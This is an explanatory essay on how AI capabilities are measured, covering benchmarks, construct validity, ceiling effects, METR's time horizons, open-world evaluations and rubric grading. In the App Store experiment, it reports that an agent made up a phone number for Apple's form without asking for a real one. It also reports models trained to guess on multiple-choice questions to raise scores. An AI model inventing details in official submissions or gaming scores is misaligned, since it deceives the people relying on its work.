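# AI capability demonstrations and the tests of research ability

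## Demonstrations, benchmarks and research tasks

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly by demonstrations, which are selected examples of what a system did, and by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In autumn 2026, evidence of both kinds appeared and was hard to reconcile. In October, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported in *Into the Unknown* that nine leading AI systems wrote 135 follow-ups to existing scientific papers and that none of the follow-ups met all the conditions the scientists had set. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of this 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had made with the AI model Claude.

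Both results are far from the everyday tasks most people use AI for. Everyday tasks are short, familiar jobs, such as drafting an email or summarising an article, that most users could set and check. A research-level task is part of producing new knowledge, and its answer is unknown or takes an expert days or more to reach. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew this contrast in *AAAR-1.0*. They noted that numerous studies had tested AI on email writing and question answering, and instead built a benchmark from researchers' own tasks, such as designing experiments and finding the weak points of a draft paper.

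### From a word problem to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts. The phenomenon is the ability of interest, the task is what the system has to do, the metric is the rule that turns its answers into a score, and the claim is what the benchmark's makers conclude about the phenomenon. The paper's example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is "exact match", which awards a point only when the answer matches the stored one.

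A problem of this type might read, "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many are left?" The stored answer is 22, and a model that outputs 22 gets the point however it arrived there. If a model gets 95 out of 100 such problems right, the score shows how well it did on those problems, but the claim that it reasons well needs further evidence.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is meant to measure. It can fail for ordinary reasons. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on their questions would not predict how well it handles large numbers.

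A test is contaminated when its answers are in a model's training data or on web pages the model can reach, so a high score may reflect recall. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that answers leak both directly and as close paraphrases. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) recommend rewording the questions or asking similar ones to see whether the score drops. If a model can solve a problem about 6 trays of rolls but not the same problem about 7 trays of buns, it has probably seen the original question before.

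It is hard to know whether a score of 60% is impressive without a human baseline, which is the score of qualified people on the same task under comparable conditions. When Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline. About half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. The review only covers papers up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better, but many of the scores that shaped opinion about AI came from benchmarks from that period.

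### One success and the attempts behind it

A demonstration usually leaves out most of this apparatus. Someone shows a case in which the system did well, often without any record of how many attempts failed. For a hard enough problem, that record hardly matters. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, could be accepted regardless of how many earlier attempts had failed. But a single success isn't enough to estimate the success rate, since a system that succeeds once in two attempts can produce the same demonstration as one that succeeds once in two thousand. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to scientific conferences and report only the acceptances.

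Some demonstrations report how many problems the AI tried. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team of mathematicians who tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Readers can calculate a success rate from these figures, at least for the kind of problems this team chose.

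The rate also depends on elicitation, the effort made to get a system's best performance through budget, tools, prompts and retries. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed but produced an improvement on a related problem. By November Alpöge had the full proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites press coverage that says the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The same coverage contrasts that work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. It is unclear how much of the change between August and November came from a better model and how much from the expert. The AlphaEvolve team told Quanta Magazine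 that encouragement such as "You can do this" also seemed to help, though they did not know why.

A system's failure is weak evidence that it lacks an ability if researchers made little effort to elicit that ability. If experts spent months helping a system succeed, the result doesn't show what the system would do alone.

Running an experiment requires an agent rather than a chatbot that only returns text. An agent is an AI model that works in steps with tools such as a computer, code and web search. The software around the model that supplies those tools, along with memory and instructions, is called its harness. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) points out that the intelligence testers credit to a model then depends on its harness. For example, a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of web searching once the model can search. The paper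 still favours testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose how the pieces fit together and partly because the whole system is what people use. To make the comparison with humans fairer, it proposes giving the people in the human baseline the same tools.

### The stages of a research project

*How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?* (Xie, Weng and colleagues, 2025) divides research into acquiring knowledge, generating ideas, testing them, and improving based on the results. The same work can be divided into smaller steps. Suppose a biologist notices that bees visit one field of clover far less than the field beside it, and wants to know why.

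The biologist starts by reading what others have found about bees, clover and whatever might keep them apart. Much of the answer at this stage already exists. A second reader can check whether a given paper reports that traffic fumes disturb foraging. It is harder to check whether the biologist has found all the relevant papers, since nobody has a complete list.

The biologist then needs a hypothesis, for example that exhaust from the road along the first field masks the scent of the flowers. The question about the bees has a right answer, but the biologist can't look it up, and a dozen other explanations are possible. Choosing one means committing a summer's work to a hunch about what is both likely and worth knowing.

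To test the idea, the biologist plans to set out pots of clover, all from one batch of seed, at several distances from the road and count the visits to each. Many other designs would work, so there is no single correct one. Some would be plainly bad, such as comparing only the two original fields, because a competent colleague would notice that this mixes up the effect of the road with that of the soil.

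Running the test is the part most like everyday work. The biologist puts out the pots, counts the bees and writes a little software to store the counts. Nobody knows the counts beforehand, but anyone with the records can check whether the biologist followed the plan. Once the biologist has chosen a statistical method, the arithmetic in the analysis has one right answer, but there is no predetermined right answer for how to interpret the result.

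Now suppose the visits come out the same at every distance. Fumes may not matter, or the wind may have blown them the other way all week. The biologist has to decide whether to repeat the test, redesign it, or drop the road as an explanation and start over with the soil. No correct answer exists in advance, and there may be none afterwards either, because nobody sees how the abandoned option would have turned out. Part of the write-up can then be checked, since every number in the paper should match the records, but whether the finding deserves a paper is again a matter of judgment.

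Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent cannot "hill-climb" (make small changes and keep those that raise a score) through the open parts of this process, such as choosing candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognising that an approach has failed. Two years earlier, the eight AI researchers and engineers whom Owen interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) had made a similar distinction about their own work. They all expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. The sample is small and AI has advanced quickly since, but their reasons concerned the nature of the tasks, for example that debugging is easier to check.

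The Riemann hypothesis does not fit neatly into this scheme. No one had a proof in advance, but mathematicians had long agreed on what would count as one, and they had a verifier, a program that checks whether a result is correct, or scores it, without relying on judgment. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that Alpöge's 17 million lines of code compiled, that the code proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. None of this required anyone to understand the argument. No program can check the biologist's paper about clover in this way, which helps explain how AI could succeed at the conjecture while failing at the follow-up papers. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the scientists who set the follow-ups had written down their conditions and the agents could read them.

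### Definitions of general capability

People care about these results partly as possible evidence of general capability, the ability to do well across many kinds of unfamiliar work rather than one trained kind. Much of the literature calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and definitions differ in ways that affect how much research ability should count.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework (2023) grades systems on performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes the framework's description of performance as the "depth" of a system's capabilities, meaning how it compares with people at a given task, and of generality as the "breadth", meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it performs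 at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms every human. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow system at the Virtuoso level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the framework because it has no category between "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees of generality based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

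Google DeepMind's later framework, by Burnell and colleagues, replaces the single grade with a profile. It lists ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. A system with a serious weakness in any faculty would probably be unable to do some things that most people can.

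Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They also use ten abilities, taken from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, and each contributes up to 10% of a total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Those models are now old, but their results show that a total can hide the complete absence of an ability. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with naming its comparison group precisely, and asks for open disclosure of how its makers adapted and weighted the human tests.

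Research appears on neither list of ten, but an older definition of generality supports using it as a test. The definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote from the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, requires systems that can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created, and research consists of such problems. Developers cannot train a model on an answer that nobody has found yet, which rules out the most direct form of contamination. A whole project also requires many abilities in sequence, so a weakness in planning or memory may well spoil the result. There is also a practical reason to test research ability, since many forecasts of explosive AI progress, as Kirgis and colleagues note, depend on agents taking over AI research.

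Most people are generally capable but never do any research. A nurse or a bus driver would fail to produce a publishable physics paper, and no one would conclude that they lack general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accordingly define AGI by the abilities that well-educated individuals commonly have. They use a separate name, "Recursive AI", for a system that could carry out all of AI research and development by itself, and they allow that it might arrive before or after AGI. Under their definition, a system could fail to write a research paper and still be generally capable. A system that produces a proof could also fall short of AGI, because it might be unable to retain what a colleague told it last week.

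The bus driver could perhaps have become a physicist, given several years and the inclination, whereas an AI model has already trained on a huge amount of scientific text and can hardly be said to lack schooling. This objection has some merit, but it concerns the capacity to learn a trade over time, and a test that gives an agent one project, with no time to learn the field first, does not measure that capacity.

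## Why everyday tasks can understate or overstate ability

A test made of everyday tasks can understate ability, overstate it, or do both. If strong systems get nearly all of the tasks right, their scores will barely differ even when their abilities differ a lot. A system can also score well and still fail at real work if developers can train directly for the tasks, or if the tasks leave out what makes the work difficult.

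### Scores near the maximum

Exam designers often assume that the chance of a right answer depends on how far the test-taker's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. The simplest formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where P is the probability of a right answer and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. As ability rises further, P creeps towards 100% in smaller and smaller steps.

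Under the formula, two systems with abilities of 4 and 6 score 98.2% and 99.8% on questions of difficulty 0, such as simple everyday requests. On questions of difficulty 5, they score 27% and 73%. The same gap in ability is obvious only on the harder test. Testers call this loss of information near a test's maximum score a ceiling effect.

Chance makes the difference between the two systems even harder to see on an easy test. On 100 easy questions, the stronger system would lead by 1.6 questions on average, but chance typically shifts that lead by about 1.4, so the two might well appear equal. On 100 hard questions, the stronger system would lead by 46, and chance would shift the lead by about six.

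Mistakes in the answer key further lower the score a model can get by answering correctly. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, cite an error rate of about 6.5% for MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and 57% for its virology questions. By 2025 the leading models were scoring close to 90% on MMLU, so the test's own errors may have accounted for a good part of the gap between their scores and 100%.

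One weakness of the formula is that nobody can observe the abilities of 4 and 6. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about how fast AI is improving need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. So a rise from 98.2% to 99.8% is compatible with a big gain in ability but isn't evidence of one. Making the questions harder also helps only up to a point. At difficulty 15, both systems would fail practically every question, so the test again couldn't separate them.

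### Small errors over many steps

Everyday tasks are also short. Suppose a job takes n steps, a system gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the system finishes the job with probability p^n. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length of job that the system finishes half the time:

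n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With p at 0.99, n is about 69 steps. With p at 0.999, it is about 693. On a test of single steps the second system would be ahead by less than one percentage point, yet it can take on jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. The first system would finish a 693-step job about once in a thousand attempts.

An unremarkable improvement on everyday tasks could matter a lot for research, where even a modest project takes hundreds of steps. But those steps are rarely independent, and the dependence can make success more or less likely.

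A system can finish longer jobs if it checks its work. Suppose a system gets 99% of steps right, then notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors. Only one step in a thousand leaves a lasting error, so the length of job it can finish about half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, although it is no better at any single step. A test of single steps would not measure this ability.

Errors do more harm when they spread to later steps. In the clover study, a program that swapped the counts from two distances would spoil every later analysis, however carefully the biologist did it. Steps also differ in difficulty. If a project has 500 routine steps and one that the system cannot do, such as recognizing that the original explanation was wrong, making the routine steps more reliable won't get the project finished.

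### Task length as a measure

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures ability directly by task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its "50%-task-completion time horizon", or time horizon, the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long it takes the AI.

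Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR arrives at the number. The version of the test in use from January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, each with a program that marks the result. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks too few succeeded, or the times were unusable for some other reason, and METR used an expert's figure instead. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

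log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time, P is the AI's chance of success, and α and β are numbers that METR chooses to match that AI's results. This is the exam formula again, with α as the ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%, which is 2^(α/β). GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes.

In January 2026, before joining METR, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too low.

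The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which reflects a ceiling effect. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, relatively few were still too hard for the newest models. With so few failures, the curve could start to fall almost anywhere. METR kept adding models to the chart until May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. They re-estimated each task's difficulty for 26 AI models and let its relationship with human time take whatever shape fitted best. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

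The flat stretch also counts against the simple model of independent steps, in which every minute of human work carries the same risk of a fatal error. Under that model, a system that finished half of all two-minute tasks would finish about one in 33,000 of the 30-minute ones, a far steeper drop than METR's data show.

How success rates change beyond the longest tasks tested matters a lot for research. A system with a horizon of ten hours, whose odds of success halve every time the task doubles in length, would finish 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of 100-hour tasks. A system with the same horizon whose steps succeed or fail independently would finish 93% of the one-hour tasks but only 0.1% of the 100-hour ones. The two would be hard to tell apart on short tasks, but the first would fairly often complete a project of several weeks if given enough attempts.

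In November 2026 METR published a new round of measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added some tasks that were far longer than the old ones and some that were more open-ended. Progress on tasks that a program can check remained exponential, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

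A model with a 12-hour horizon on software tasks may still fail at other 12-hour jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, because Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on other benchmarks. But a factor of 33 is hard to explain unless tidy tasks also differ from the work people do in companies.

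### What ordinary users notice

The ceiling effect has a counterpart in public opinion. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, a TIME magazine article, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) argued that AI was still improving, despite many headlines suggesting it had stalled, but in areas where most people never look. In June 2023 the best model barely beat guessing on the hardest of a set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 was outscoring human experts on them, and in December its successor o3 did better still. Few people noticed these gains, because few do graduate-level science, but people did notice when a chatbot miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

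Lovely worried that politicians would dismiss AI because of such blunders and be unprepared for what it could do. The argument has held up well in describing how the public can lose track of AI's abilities, since the everyday blunders and the expert-level scores were both real.

Some of the evidence in Lovely's TIME essay now looks weaker. Lovely cited a jump from 4.4% to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, but code that passes such tests is often not good enough for a project's maintainers to accept. Lovely also suggested that AI was already speeding up science. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely's companion post, supported this with a paper reporting that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. MIT later disowned the paper, and Lovely removed it from the TIME essay. The remaining evidence shows better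 test results but gives much less reason to think they had made any difference to research.

The economist Tyler Cowen looked at the same gap from the users' side, though not in direct reply to Lovely. His 2025 Marginal Revolution post *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress* proposes measuring AI the way economists measure the cost of living, by weighting each item by how much of it people consume. People mostly use AI for fairly easy tasks such as standard legal advice, homework, travel plans and recipes. Cowen would weight progress on each task by the time people spend on it or, better, by what they would pay for it.

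Cowen expected such a measure to show enormous progress since 2022 but much less in the future, because once the legal advice is correct it can't get much better. A later Marginal Revolution post, *How to think about AI progress*, adds that gains on hard problems, such as those in the biosciences, will take years to reach daily life. New drugs still have to go through clinical trials and regulators. Cowen therefore expects people to complain, mostly wrongly, that AI has stalled.

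Cowen and Lovely agree on more than it first appears, and the exam formula shows where they differ. Suppose 90% of what people ask has difficulty 0 and 10% has difficulty 5. The systems with abilities of 4 and 6 would then score 91% and 97% on Cowen's basket. Those scores fairly summarize how much better the second system serves today's users, but they hide that the success rate on the hard requests, which were Lovely's concern, rises from 27% to 73%.

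Another difficulty with using the basket to measure ability is that a new ability starts with a weight of almost zero, because people don't use AI for things it cannot do. Cowen recognises that baskets change and suggests that researchers could estimate how people will use AI in five years and track progress on those uses. This would help, but it would require forecasting the abilities that the basket is meant to measure.

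Existing benchmarks don't provide the everyday measure that Cowen wants either. Miller and Tang started from a survey of 18,000 Danish workers and a dataset of more than four million prompts to Claude to find out what people use AI for. They sorted the uses into six kinds: technical assistance, reviewing work, generating text and ideas, finding information, summarising, and structuring data. Reviewing work, which covers anything from correcting homework to checking the tone of an email, was relevant to 58.9% of use among the 100 most common tasks, second to technical assistance at 65.1%. But they found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

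The percentages are rough because two people did the sorting by hand and Claude's users probably include a higher proportion of programmers than the general public does. These limitations are unlikely to explain the gap in coverage. AI companies were publishing scores in competition mathematics while nobody had a standard score for checking a colleague's draft, one of the most common things people asked the models to do. This may be because the task has no single right answer to grade against.

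### Tidy tasks and incidental obstacles

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* discusses how benchmarks can both understate and overstate ability. To turn a task into a benchmark, someone has to specify it precisely and find a way to mark it automatically. The paper points out that this also makes the task ideal for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high mark. Developers use some platforms for both testing and training. Even if the test questions stay secret, a model may have practised on thousands of very similar ones.

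Training towards a score can make a model worse at the job. The paper's example is multiple-choice medical questions, where always guessing raises the score, although a doctor who always guessed would be dangerous. Benchmarks also leave out most of the mess of real work, such as unclear requests and unexpected events that no one could build into a closed test environment.

The same tests can also miss abilities, partly because of cost. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Hundreds of tasks on that scale would be too expensive for any benchmark, so most give the system only a small budget. Benchmarks also report averages, but someone who wants early warning of a new ability needs to know what a system can do at its best, with plenty of resources and with help around obstacles unrelated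 to the task.

Such obstacles are common. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors, can stop an agent that would otherwise have booked the flight or found the document. A website may also limit how many requests an agent can make. In each case the agent gets a zero, and readers can't tell why from the score.

Refusals can have an even larger effect. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic put filters in front of the model to screen prompts for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. If a filter flagged a prompt, the system either refused to answer or passed the prompt to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI published scores for both cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 ranked second with a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 filled in, but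 94th with 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure.

Neither figure measures Fable 5's ability in science, because the higher one mixes the answers of two models and the lower one counts blocked questions as wrong. Leaving out the blocked questions wouldn't fix this, since they may have been harder or easier than the rest. Which figure to use depends on the purpose. A chemist deciding whether to subscribe needs to know how often the product will answer. Assessing what the underlying model could do without its filters would require a test that only Anthropic could run.

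The damage was also easy to overlook because few of the tasks in Vals AI's overall index triggered the filters. Counting refusals as failures lowered the index score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Ordinary office work would seldom trigger the filters, but many tests of research ability take their questions from biology, chemistry and AI engineering, which are more likely to.

### An agent in the App Store

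*Open-World Evaluations* (Kapoor et al.) arranges existing tests in five levels, from cheap and simple to expensive and realistic. The fourth level involves logs, which are records of what an agent did at each step.

| Level | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | MMLU, GPQA | Users seldom ask multiple-choice questions |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench | The exchanges are short |
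| Agent tasks, outcome only | SWE-bench | The score shows whether the agent succeeded but not how |
| Agent tasks with analysis of logs | METR's time horizon | The tasks are fixed in advance and the environment is closed |
| Open-world evaluations | Publishing a phone app | Others cannot easily repeat or compare the results |

The boundaries between the table's rows are loose. OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of long professional tasks, belongs near the bottom when experts grade the work, as OpenAI intended. But many published results come from a version that an AI model grades, and this version is much closer to an ordinary agent benchmark.

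An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may step in when something incidental blocks the agent, and they read the logs closely afterwards. Shadow evaluations apply a similar approach to research. An agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result.

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose an easy app to test whether the agent could handle everything besides the code, including certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness called OpenClaw, and had its own computer and accounts. The researchers told it that this was a test and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

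The agent built a breathing-exercise app, completed the paperwork and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a crash in the harness. The fifth was the agent's fault: it lost track of where to find the login details it had been given, asked for help, and then found another key that let it continue. A benchmark that ended the run at the first unrecoverable error would have recorded a failure, while one that checked only whether the app appeared in the store would have recorded a success and missed the interventions.

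The experiment revealed more ability than a benchmark might have, along with some flaws that a pass mark would have hidden. The logs show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and a store screenshot had visible formatting errors.

A small budget can also make a test understate an agent's ability. The whole run cost about $1,000, but development and submission took only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent reorganised its checks without being prompted and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A test with a $100 limit would have ended before Apple's decision, even though the agent had done almost all of the real work for $25.

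But it was one run with one agent. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still have succeeded on that run, and in 20 attempts it would have a 64% chance of at least one success to show. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two different agents do. They recommend reporting, where possible, how success varies with the number of attempts or the money spent.

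Human help is another weak point, because someone has to decide which obstacles are incidental. Kapoor and colleagues counted the harness crash as an infrastructure problem and acknowledge that this was a judgment call. Using a real setting makes the test convincing but hard to repeat, since websites change and agents may find accounts of earlier runs online.

People can also agree on what the agent did and still disagree about how good it was. Enthusiasts saw the C compiler as months of expert work done in days, and it was impressive compared with earlier AI. Critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce, and by that standard it was poor. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to state before the run which ability they are testing and what a success would show.

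### How benchmark makers support their claims

Few benchmark makers meet even the more basic version of that demand. The most systematic check so far is the review by Bean and colleagues, which found that barely half of 445 benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. The reviewers began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

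Bean and colleagues' findings fit the complaint that benchmarks favour whatever is easy to mark. Exact matching against a stored answer was part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks. Complete real-world tasks were rare, and 28.5% of the benchmarks relied entirely on artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, nearly half used a contested definition.

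Only 16.0% reported the uncertainty in their scores or used a statistical test to compare models. This omission is serious when scores are near the maximum. If the two systems that score 98.2% and 99.8% are compared on one run of 100 questions, a reader who sees only the resulting scores can't tell that the lead is about as large as chance would produce.

In most cases the review relied on one expert to do the main coding, and where two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without going through a conference, including some of the most influential. More importantly, Bean and colleagues counted the papers that offered evidence of validity but did not test whether that evidence was good.

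In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), Kearns, one of the reviewers, looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain many language models' scores on 19 short tasks, including logic puzzles, interpreting dates and spotting sarcasm. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. This could reflect a general ability or model size, since bigger models do better on nearly everything. After Kearns allowed for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

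The standard statistical method, borrowed from research on human intelligence, found one dominant ability that explained 72% of what the scores had in common. Kearns suspected that this ability was largely a stand-in for model size. In Kearns's alternative method, a model's size influences its abilities, which determine its scores, apart from some measurement error. This method found two main abilities, which explained 41% and 36%.

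Kearns then compared the new method with one from computer science, which condenses each model's scores into a few numbers without allowing for measurement error. Kearns used both to predict the top fifth of scores on a task from the remaining scores on it and the models' results on the other 18 tasks. The new method had a smaller error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. It also isn't clear that the single dominant ability broke up because the new method allowed for size. Kearns's method assumes that scores flatten out near the top and bottom, as in the exam formula, whereas the standard method from intelligence research assumes a straight line. When Kearns kept the flattening and left size out, the main abilities explained almost the same shares, 41% and 37%. Much of what looked like a single general ability may have come from treating a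 point gained near the ceiling as equal to a point gained in the middle.

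## How open-ended work is graded and how reliable the grades are

Open-ended research has no answer key, so someone has to judge the work, and competent judges often disagree. Its score therefore depends on the grader as well as the AI system.

### Ways to grade work without a stored answer

Suppose an agent has written a paper on why bees avoid the clover beside the road. A grader could compare it with a reference, such as a biologist's paper on the same question. This assumes that the reference is right and that other good answers would resemble it. If the biologist wrongly blamed traffic fumes, an agent that correctly blamed the soil would lose marks. The blog post *Boundlessness Overtaking Benchmarks* objects to the second assumption, because people write very different literature reviews from the same sources and a difference isn't necessarily an error.

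Shanghai AI Laboratory's *ResearchClawBench* (2026) uses a reference more loosely. It gives agents the data and background literature for a published paper but hides the paper itself. Work that matches the paper gets 50 points out of 100, so work that improves on it can score higher. But the marking criteria still come from the paper, so a better answer of a different kind may go unrewarded.

Grading with a rubric, a list of separate criteria, assumes that experts can say in advance what good work must contain. In pairwise preference grading, the grader only chooses the better of two papers. This is often easier than giving a mark, but it assumes that a ranking is enough, and the grader has to choose one paper even when both are bad.

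In peer review, other researchers read a paper and recommend whether to publish it. This depends on reviewers having the expertise and time to find the paper's faults, and on those faults being visible in the text. The authors who grade shadow evaluations know the question better than most reviewers would, but Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these graders also know an AI wrote the work and may prefer their own approach.

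An automated judge is an AI model that grades another system's work. It can apply a rubric, compare papers or write a review, and it is cheap enough to use on thousands of submissions. Anyone who uses one assumes that it can distinguish sound work from work that only looks sound. Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with human graders, but this agreement is weak evidence if the human grades are unreliable.

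### Writing and scoring a rubric

To write a rubric, experts turn a general requirement into questions that a grader can answer from the submission. "The study should separate the effect of the road from that of the soil" might become "Did every pot contain the same soil?" and "Were there pots at four or more distances?" They can also give the items different weights. In a *ResearchClawBench* task about black holes, reading in and summarising the observations correctly is worth 20% of the marks, and calculating what they rule out is worth 30%.

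Partial scoring gives a submission marks for each item it passes, whereas strict scoring requires it to pass every item. Suppose the clover rubric gives 30% for using the same soil, 20% for discussing the wind and 50% for counts that match the records. A paper with invented counts would be worthless but could still score 50%. Strict scoring would fail that paper, but it would also fail one with real counts that didn't discuss the wind.

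The gap between the two scores grows as rubrics get longer. If a rubric has 40 items and each submission has an independent 95% chance of passing each one, the average partial score is 95%, but only about 13% of submissions pass all 40 (0.95^40). Lowering the pass mark slightly, to 36 items, would raise the share that pass to about 95%. In practice failures tend to cluster, because one invented experiment can make a submission fail several items. With the same average score, more than 13% of submissions would then pass all 40.

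Rubric makers also have to decide how to score partly met items. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) grades AI-written reports on about 300 items per question, each for a particular link between two topics that the report should cover. The judge can mark each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, but the final score counts partial satisfaction as zero, so a report that partially covered every link would score the same as one that covered none of them.

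### Agreement beyond chance

Two graders who both toss coins will agree on about half of all pass-or-fail decisions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here "observed" is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and "chance" is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same mix of grades at random. If they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the chance level.

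The same 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance if both graders pass 90% of submissions, because chance alone would then produce 82% agreement (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa would be about −0.1.

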